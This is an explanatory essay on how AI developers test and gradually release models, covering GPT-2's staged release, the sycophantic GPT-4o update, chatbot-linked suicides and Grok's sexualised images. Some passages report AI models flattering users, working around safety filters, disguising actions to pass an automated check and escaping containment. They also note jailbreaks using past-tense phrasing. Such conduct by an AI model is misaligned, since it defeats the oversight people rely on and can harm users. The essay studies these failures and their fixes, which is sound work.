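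The trial turned out to be too small to detect a modest effect. The team had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people completed them, the team calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more likely to succeed, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit.

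The trial does not show how much help later models give. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and better models may make fewer of these mistakes. A text conversation may remain a poor way to learn what healthy cells look like. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain them. A year later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known weapon. This doesn't contradict the trial, because Anthropic was judging a different model using different tests. The trial still gives reason not to treat a later model's high score on a written test as a measure of what a beginner can do with that model.

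Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours to work on a problem using Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for helping to create new weapons, but asked what score would have reached it. He also doubted that this method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

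### How a model tends to behave

Developers estimate a model's tendencies by running it through many simulated conversations and tasks and counting how often it behaves in particular ways. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often. Those tests did not include the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

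Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. While Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 internally, monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs examined. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90 percent chance of missing it, and a tester would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce it 10,000 times a day.

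Testers may also miss problems they don't think to look for. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Red-teaming can find problems that no fixed test includes, but the results depend on who does it, how many attempts they make and what tools the model has. Putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past some models' safety training.

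The best evidence that developers are getting better at controlling models' behaviour comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase.

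Developers set out to improve this and made a large gain, which is evidence that they can do more than hope a model will behave. But several hours is not long for a determined attacker. The Institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and some companies' protections were much weaker than others'. The abilities that these safeguards are meant to restrict were also growing. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, compared with just over 10 percent in early 2024. Some of the improvement in safeguards may come from separate filters that screen users' requests. These filters make a hosted service safer, but they don't show that the model itself has become more trustworthy.

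### Why it behaves that way

AI developers mostly don't understand a model well enough to work out how it will respond to an input nobody has tried, the way an engineer can work out how a bridge will respond to a new load. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to a particular output, because what a model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of numbers. Methods for looking inside models rely on large simplifications and can give misleading results when used badly.

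Developers can predict only a little about a model's behavior from how they trained it. Training rewards something measurable, such as predicting the next word, which only partly matches what developers want, such as accurate and helpful answers. Similarly, a model that learned in safety training to refuse a request in English may comply when asked in a language that was rare in its training data.

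Developers therefore rely on indirect arguments. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that affect their behaviour generally and that the company has not noticed. It gives four main reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic says each reason makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. Combining them is reasonable if each could be wrong independently of the others, but it adds much less if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, such as that a misaligned model would show some sign of it.

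It can be reasonable to release a model without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked, and they had good evidence that it was effective. But they were giving the same drug for much the same complaints, whereas people constantly ask a general-purpose model to do things that no one has tested. An explanation of how the model works would be most useful in those cases.

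### What its use does to society

Before release, a developer can write an impact assessment, test the model with a few organisations and extrapolate from the effects of earlier models. This provides limited evidence, because a model's effects depend on how millions of people change their habits over months and years. Developers also don't know everywhere their models are used. Bengio and colleagues point out that one model can support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that neither developers nor regulators can easily keep track of them all.

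Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most serious failures in use are easy to miss. Someone checks an assistant's answers carefully at first, finds that they are usually right, and gradually stops checking. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the resulting mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Repeating the original tests might not reveal this, because the model may still perform as well as it did at release. They also worry that organisations will lose the ability to notice errors, in which case AI would weaken the process of correction that gradual release depends on. Their paper is a perspective based on other people's research, and they do not estimate how common these problems are.

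Researchers study social effects after release, but the results are often hard to interpret. AI companion apps, for example, have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness. The apps may have made these users lonelier, or people who were becoming lonely may have turned to the apps.

Such studies are also slow compared with the pace of releases. Hong's team finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results six months later, even though the study covered only one narrow set of skills. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then announced their successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that rate, a study that followed pupils through a school year would describe a model that its developer had replaced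 several times.

Knowledge of social effects therefore lags furthest behind deployment. The science of explaining models may be just as immature, but researchers can work on it before release, and a developer can partly make up for its gaps by testing more. For social effects, more testing can't replace evidence about how people live with a model.

As in Gans's model of learning by doing, developers would learn little about these effects by waiting longer to release a model. But they don't automatically learn about them by releasing it either. If every school gets the model in the same week, researchers have no schools without it for comparison, so a trial in some schools works only if the others wait for the results.

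## Iterative deployment: how it works and what it has found

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of AI systems one after another and using what is learned from each to make the next one safer. Staged access means giving a single system to more users over time. A developer might expand access to a model from 50 companies to 5,000 on a fixed timetable and learn nothing along the way. An ordinary product update also replaces one system with another, but usually because the developer thinks customers will prefer the new version. It counts as iterative deployment only if the developer looks for risks in each version and uses the findings to decide what to do with the next.

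A company that releases first and reacts later may also fix its product eventually. But it has not limited how many people a fault can reach or assigned anyone to look for faults, so it learns about them from the people they have hurt.

For iterative deployment to work as a safety method, five conditions have to hold:

1. Few people meet a fault, or the system is too weak to do them much harm.
2. Somebody is watching for the kinds of fault that might appear.
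3. The developer can stop the system or go back to an earlier one.
4. What the developer learns changes the next system, or stops it.
5. The developer has time to make those changes before the next system arrives.

The third condition is much easier to meet with a hosted service than with open weights. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz concludes that a developer can responsibly move much faster if it does not release its model's weights. He supports iterative deployment for current models, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

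Time is probably the hardest condition for developers to meet. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A leak can also cut short the time a developer planned to take. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

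### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI first tried something like this with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version about 8 percent of the size instead. OpenAI called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

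In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It published a version about a quarter of the full size, followed by one half the full size in August and the full model in November. Each step gave the public a stronger model, so this was an early form of iterative deployment. OpenAI also staged access by giving selected research partners the larger versions before everyone else.

In research by partners at Cornell University, which OpenAI summarised in August, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A later Cornell survey scored the credibility of the quarter-size model at 6.07 out of 10, the half-size model at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another partner, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute,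 found that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. The company thought a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. To see why, suppose one post in 100 on a website is machine-written and a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of post. People would have written about five out of every six posts it flags.

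By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. This was a serious limitation, because OpenAI could not monitor people who ran the published models on their own computers. It could halt further releases at any stage, but it could not take back models it had already published.

OpenAI did not control the timetable either. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who built an open copy, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release did little good when others could repeat the work so easily, but might set a useful precedent. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar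 view. Other developers had released larger models by November, and it completed the staged release mainly to give the field a worked example.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director during the episode, looked back on it five years later in an essay quoted by Willison (2024). He thought that harms forecast from a good understanding of the technology do eventually happen, but that forecasters have been bad at predicting when, how widely and how severely. This is a reason to prefer small trials to predictions, and not to treat a quiet nine months as proof that a worry was unfounded.

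### ChatGPT and the argument from gradual progress

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free hosted service, so the company could watch how people used the system and change it for everyone at once. The launch met the third condition far better than GPT-2's release had, but it did much worse at limiting exposure because anyone could sign up.

Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT's launch mattered mainly because it set off a huge increase in interest in AI and spending on it, brought OpenAI money and attention, and turned it into a product company. If he is right, OpenAI learned a lot from the release about how people use a chatbot, but every developer would have less time to apply such lessons.

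OpenAI set out the general argument three months later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It wanted to deploy weaker versions of the technology first, to avoid people having only "one shot to get it right". It argued that expert predictions had mostly been wrong, so developers needed to learn from each deployment and adjust quickly. It also argued that gradual change would give governments time to regulate AI.

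The 2023 plan contained more limits than people usually remember. OpenAI expected to become more cautious as its systems approached artificial general intelligence. It said it would change its plans significantly if deployment did more harm than good, for example by helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race. It also wanted independent audits before new releases and public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or pull a model from use.

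*How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's 2025 statement, bases iterative deployment on the claim that progress is continuous. Mowshowitz disputes this. He thinks several of OpenAI's own models since GPT-2 brought something close to a sudden change, and that the most dangerous changes will be those that defeat existing safety methods. Lessons from one system would then fail when developers most needed them. OpenAI partly allows for this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. But if a lesson might not carry over, the developer has to test whether it does before relying on it, which is a reason to take smaller steps between models.

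### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

In the 2025 statement, OpenAI cited its decision to hold back GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" it had shown when it still expected a sudden jump to general intelligence.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, disputed this in posts on X that Nolan reported. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He added that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He also thought the passage made people who urged caution look like alarmists and put the burden of proof on them, which is why he warned about a company that keeps shipping until it sees overwhelming evidence of danger.

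Documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's history. The February announcement, which he co-wrote, gave deceptive, biased and abusive text as the reasons for withholding the model and did not mention a sudden leap. He somewhat overstates how consistent the process was, because OpenAI did not settle on releasing the model in steps until May. OpenAI's claim that it was practising for more powerful systems also has some support. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that a field hoping to build artificial general intelligence would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. But wanting practice does not imply that OpenAI expected such systems to arrive suddenly.

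It is harder to say whether OpenAI shifted the burden of proof. Elsewhere in the same statement, it promised to start reducing risks before they had fully developed, including some that were not yet causing harm, which is close to the opposite of waiting for overwhelming evidence. Still, the passage on GPT-2 encourages readers to judge a precaution by whether the harm arrived. If a harm has a one in ten chance of happening, a reasonable precaution against it will look unnecessary nine times out of ten. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that the purpose of going step by step was to find out whether they were justified.

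OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. The closest it came to a reply was more than a year later, when Altman wrote that the worry about GPT-2 had been "misplaced" but had led the company to discover iterative deployment. He thereby conceded the connection Brundage had insisted on. In the same document, Altman wrote that minimising harm would mean "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing limits as evidence came in. As written, this approach places the burden of proof where Brundage wanted it.

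### The GPT-4o update

About seven weeks after Brundage's complaint, OpenAI had to decide whether vague doubts were enough to hold back an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

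The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models after they have learned from text. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI made several changes, including adding a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

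Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand reported that it "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

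OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got it back before paying users. The faulty version was in full use for about two days before the first fix, and some people still had it on the fifth day after the rollout began.

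The rollback was fast, and withdrawing one update was easier than retiring GPT-4o altogether, which some users later resisted.

The episode is a weaker example of limited exposure. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company expanded the release from a small trial to all of them in two days. If only a tenth of them used the new version before the first fix, it reached 50 million people. The rollback came too late for anyone who had already quarrelled with a relative or stopped a treatment on the model's advice, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had followed such advice.

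A longer trial might not have helped. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. These measure whether users like the answers, and the fault was that the answers were too focused on pleasing users. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have produced the same wrong result with more statistical confidence. Limiting exposure protects people while a developer looks for faults, but the developer still needs measures that can detect those faults.

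The case is also weaker evidence for the limits of testing than it first appears, because OpenAI already knew about this kind of fault. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but it had not made that research part of its launch process. A suitable test might well have caught the fault before release.

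OpenAI learned from real use that more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had realised. No test of the model could have revealed this, because it was a fact about users. It made a flaw in the model's personality much more serious.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and act on its testers' doubts even when the metrics looked good. It would sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It would also announce small updates and their known limitations, which it had not done this time because it expected the change to be subtle. Willison (2025), who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the second to a good engineering report after a service failure. Because OpenAI published this explanation instead of quietly restoring the old model, other developers could learn from it too.

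### The long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote about an internal model that could work on one problem for hours or days. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The persistence that made the model good at mathematics also caused trouble, because it often kept looking for a way around technical restrictions, where earlier models had usually given up and gone back to the user.

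OpenAI's safeguards were poorly suited to such a model because they mostly judged one action at a time. The model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable and reach a result that nobody would have approved. In one case it disguised part of what it was doing to get past an automated check, and wrote in its comments that this was the purpose. A person or program reviewing the whole session could have detected the problem.

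OpenAI paused access and made four main changes. It turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which the model had been bad at. It built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it and alert the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and when it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

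This case fits the conditions much better than the GPT-4o case does. The users were OpenAI's own staff, who were well placed to notice something odd. The company could cut off access without disrupting any customers, and it changed both the model and its tests before restoring access. It also found a kind of failure it had not foreseen when it built its tests, whereas with GPT-4o it had failed to test for a fault it knew about.

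But a model can still reach the outside world even when outsiders can't use it. The model got past the restrictions meant to contain it in order to publish its training technique. Six successive record-setting entries in a public programming contest then used the technique, and a rival company's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, picked it up from the public page. Something harmful could have spread the same way.

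The evidence that the repairs worked is encouraging but limited. OpenAI did the replays itself, gave no figures for them, and noted that the model does not always repeat the same action in the same situation. It also did not say how much staff had used the model since it restored access, so several weeks without a serious failure may mean little. It reported no outside review of that decision, although in 2023 it had wanted independent audits before new releases. What OpenAI learned here also did not prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face during a separate evaluation in the same month.

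### When use becomes training

In both cases OpenAI decided what to learn from the faults it found. Models can also learn from their own deployment in ways nobody chose. People publish some of a chatbot's answers, such as code that works or a review they like, and throw away the rest. Developers then train later models on text collected from the web, which includes the published answers.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, show that this amounts to a hidden form of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that OpenAI used on GPT-4o. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to request x. A basic reinforcement learning method changes the model in the direction

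R × ∇log π(y|x)

where R is the reward and ∇log π(y|x) is the change that would make that answer more likely. Suppose R is 1 for every answer that people keep and 0 for every answer they discard. The discarded answers drop out, and the model moves towards the ones people kept. Ordinary training on a collection of the kept answers moves it in the same direction. The users have in effect set the reward, though none of them meant to. Corrêa and colleagues extend the proof to collections that include the answers of earlier models, which count with different weights.

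They also tested how strong the effect could be by giving a small open model 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds: stacking blocks, planning the work of Mars rovers, and pushing boxes through a maze. A program kept the shortest correct solution to each puzzle the model solved, and the team trained the next version of the model on these solutions. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many block and box puzzles as at the start, and five times as many rover puzzles. It also found longer plans. In the block puzzles, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the later model's had up to 35.

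Selection improved the model because a program checked the puzzles and rewarded correct answers. People on the internet also select for what is funny, flattering or outrageous. Corrêa and colleagues warn that these preferences could build up over several generations of models and work against safety training. They did not measure this effect, and their experiment used one small model under controlled conditions.

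GPT-4o gives some reason to take the warning seriously, because it shows what can happen when users' approval has too much influence on training. But OpenAI had added user approval as a training signal on purpose and could reduce its influence after finding the problem. Developers don't set the strength of a preference that a model picks up from web text, and they may not know the model has it. Rolling back a faulty model also doesn't remove its published answers from the web, where the next model may learn from them.

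### Faults that nobody records

A developer can learn only from the faults it notices. Users complained about GPT-4o because its flattery was easy to see. They would be much less likely to report an assistant that gave slightly bad advice in a confident tone, or a reviewer who had stopped reading what the assistant wrote. A company might fix every reported fault over many releases and become steadily more confident, while unreported faults carried over from each model to the next.

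Kasneci and Kasneci therefore want organisations to record near misses (errors that could have done harm but did not), along with the odd behaviour and improvised workarounds that often come before an accident. They recommend simple reporting channels, protection for people who raise concerns, and a routine for turning reports into new tests. They also suggest putting deliberate errors into ordinary work to see whether anyone catches them. This would help with the hardest cases because it measures how well people are checking before anything goes wrong.

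Both of OpenAI's cases contain a signal of this kind. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had noticed a real problem, but no rule required the company to act on their concern. In the replays of the long-running model, one disruptive command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI recorded and published the incident, although it would not have appeared in a count of actual harm.

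Kasneci and Kasneci also call for shared collections of incidents, so that companies can test their own models for faults found in others. They don't have evidence on how much this would reduce harm. Companies also have a reason not to share, because a developer that publishes all its near misses will look more dangerous than a competitor that publishes none. A voluntary system would therefore probably get the most information from the companies that were already the most careful.

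## Which harms can be corrected afterwards

After someone notices a fault, correcting it takes four steps: stopping the cause, limiting the spread of what the system has already produced, repairing the harm or compensating for it, and preventing a repeat. Different people often have to take these steps. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 by itself, but a user who had already acted on bad advice needed help that OpenAI could not supply.

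A developer that promises to fix problems usually means the first of these four acts and perhaps the last. The injured person cares more about repair, which is often the hardest.

### Deaths and crises linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters and imitations of celebrities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts her allegations that the chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Other families brought similar cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility.

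A chatbot's part in a death is hard to establish. Suicide usually has several causes, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward and treated the app as a product, so that the law on defective products could apply. As the law firm Wisner Baum points out, this ruling was procedural, not a finding of liability. The parties settled before a trial could decide whether anyone was liable.

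OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Earlier in the month it was published, Altman had put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so this comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

The figure is not a count of people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the people it includes would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. The figure is also a rough estimate, because such conversations are so rare that OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real ones.

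OpenAI already knew that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. It acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the Raines sued, and also said that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked because they rated it as less serious than it was. A week later it announced a 120-day programme. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) lists stronger protections for teenagers, easier access to emergency services, and routing some distressed users to a slower model that followed safety guidelines more consistently.

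OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing example answers and rating the system's responses. OpenAI compared the new version with its August release and asked clinicians to compare it with the older GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Weekly users showing signs | Fall in bad responses in real use | Good responses on a hard test, before and after | Fall in bad responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
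|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.07% | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

This is a large improvement for a single update, and it reached users of the default model at the same time, only five and a half weeks after the Raines' lawsuit. But OpenAI did not publish how often the model gave bad responses in real use before the update, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people still receive them. For example, if 2 percent of those 1.2 million people got a bad response in a typical week before the update, a 65 percent reduction would lower the number from 24,000 people to 8,400.

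On the hard test for suicide and self-harm, the new model still failed 9 percent of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so ordinary ones should go better. The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was acceptable, which limits how precisely anyone can measure progress. All these figures describe what the model wrote, so they don't show whether fewer people came to harm.

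OpenAI's most useful preventive step was probably adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. OpenAI knew about flattery before the GPT-4o update but had no launch test for it. A model that encourages unhealthy attachment should now fail a test before release.

Character.AI acted more slowly but made a more drastic change. It added pop-up messages directing users to mental health resources, and on 29 October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Minors could still make stories and videos. The announcement came a year after Garcia's lawsuit and about 20 months after her son's death. The company first limited minors to two hours of conversation a day and then reduced the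 limit, because it thought some would find a sudden end difficult.

A ban like this depends on knowing who is under 18, which is difficult when people can join with an email address. It also applies to only one company, so a teenager who wants a companion can go to another app, perhaps one with fewer safeguards and less legal scrutiny.

### Who compensates the injured

Compensation cannot undo a death, but it can help a family and gives companies a reason to take care. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had invested heavily in the company, agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The agreement covered five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN reporting in Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen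 suicides* (2026).

Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It would have been in difficulty even without the lawsuits, because it spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month.

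Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms gets the business without its old debts, so people with claims against the old company must be paid mainly from the proceeds of the sale. In the United States, that money generally goes first to secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. People with injury claims are usually among the unsecured creditors, who divide what remains.

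Character.AI's bankruptcy may not leave much money to divide among those it owes. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the chatbot platform with a bid worth over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. If Disney pays in cash, the two bids will bring in about $45 million in cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the debts at more than $50 million. A Delaware judge is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

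The families who settled early are probably better off than those who came later, though bankruptcy can complicate any payments they are still owed. Gibbs Mura (2026), a law firm, announced a new suit over harm to children on 13 August, two months before the bankruptcy filing. A bankruptcy normally freezes such cases against the company. The plaintiffs might still pursue a solvent defendant such as Google if the facts support it, but most small AI companies have no wealthy backer to sue.

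Someone who discovers an injury after the sale is in an even harder position. American courts have sometimes protected such people. General Motors sold its business to a new company in 2009. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches to sue the new company, because the old one had known of the defect and not told them. But an injured person should not have to rely on winning an argument like that.

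In the earlier worked example, a developer that bore a tenth of the harm preferred to release early. Bankruptcy can give even a fully liable developer the same incentive, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Nuclear operators in the United States have to carry insurance in advance, but Character.AI's users had no comparable guarantee of compensation.

The sale also involves users' conversations from roughly 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the transfer. They had already told the court that any sale must deal with child safety and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company replied that the buyer would use the information to keep the service running and would not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion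 of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

Leaving out the accounts may not remove everything the company learned from them. Character.AI acknowledges that it trains models on users' conversations, and Jones points out that a model may retain personal information after the company deletes the original chats. It is not known whether Sewell Setzer's conversations are among the training data. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made the weight-loss company WW and its Kurbo programme destroy any models built with data collected from young children. A judge could in principle order something similar for Character.AI's models, because one company controls the servers they are stored on.

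### Sexualised images made with Grok

AI-generated images don't stay on the servers that made them. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X made it easy for users to edit posted photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. People began replying to photographs of women, telling Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, where the women and people they knew could see them.

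The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The totals depend on what counts as sexualised, and the larger one includes images of people in underwear and swimwear. A sample of finished images also can't show how many were made by altering a real person's photograph without consent.

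Because Grok is a hosted service, its owner could have switched the feature off within hours. Instead, on 9 January X restricted image generation in replies to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still offered it free. On 14 January, 16 days after the start of the sampled period, X announced that it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. At the average rate in the larger estimate, Grok produced about 270,000 sexualised images on each day of delay.

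Even then the block was incomplete. After the announcement, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other, and it produced sexualised versions for most of their requests, even when they said the person had not consented. Being able to withdraw a feature does little to limit harm if the company acts slowly or half-heartedly. X faced no technical obstacle to acting sooner. By the time of the second restriction, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

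The main American law on limiting the spread of such images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including realistic fakes, without their consent. It also requires social networks and similar platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces the removal duty.

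Platforms had a year to prepare, so the duty began only on 19 May 2026, four months after the Grok images appeared. The criminal part was already in force.

Even now, many of the Grok images would fall outside the law. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, and a fake picture of a schoolteacher in a bikini usually contains neither. Victims have to find and report each image that the law does cover, and a cropped or altered copy may no longer count as identical. The duty applies only to public platforms that mainly host users' material, so it excludes email and files on people's phones. A website run from abroad may ignore it.

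The Act can still do a lot of good. Much of the injury comes from acquaintances, employers and strangers seeing the image, and fewer of them will see it if a large platform removes it quickly. Victims can also use StopNCII, a free service that creates a digital fingerprint of an image without uploading it, so that participating platforms can recognise copies. These measures limit further exposure, but they can't retrieve an image that someone saved in the first hour or make a classmate forget having seen it.

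The Take It Down Act gives victims no right to sue for damages. Some women sued xAI under other laws in January 2026, and the Senate passed a bill that month that would let victims sue the people who make sexual deepfakes of them. But those people may be impossible to identify, or have too little money to be worth suing.

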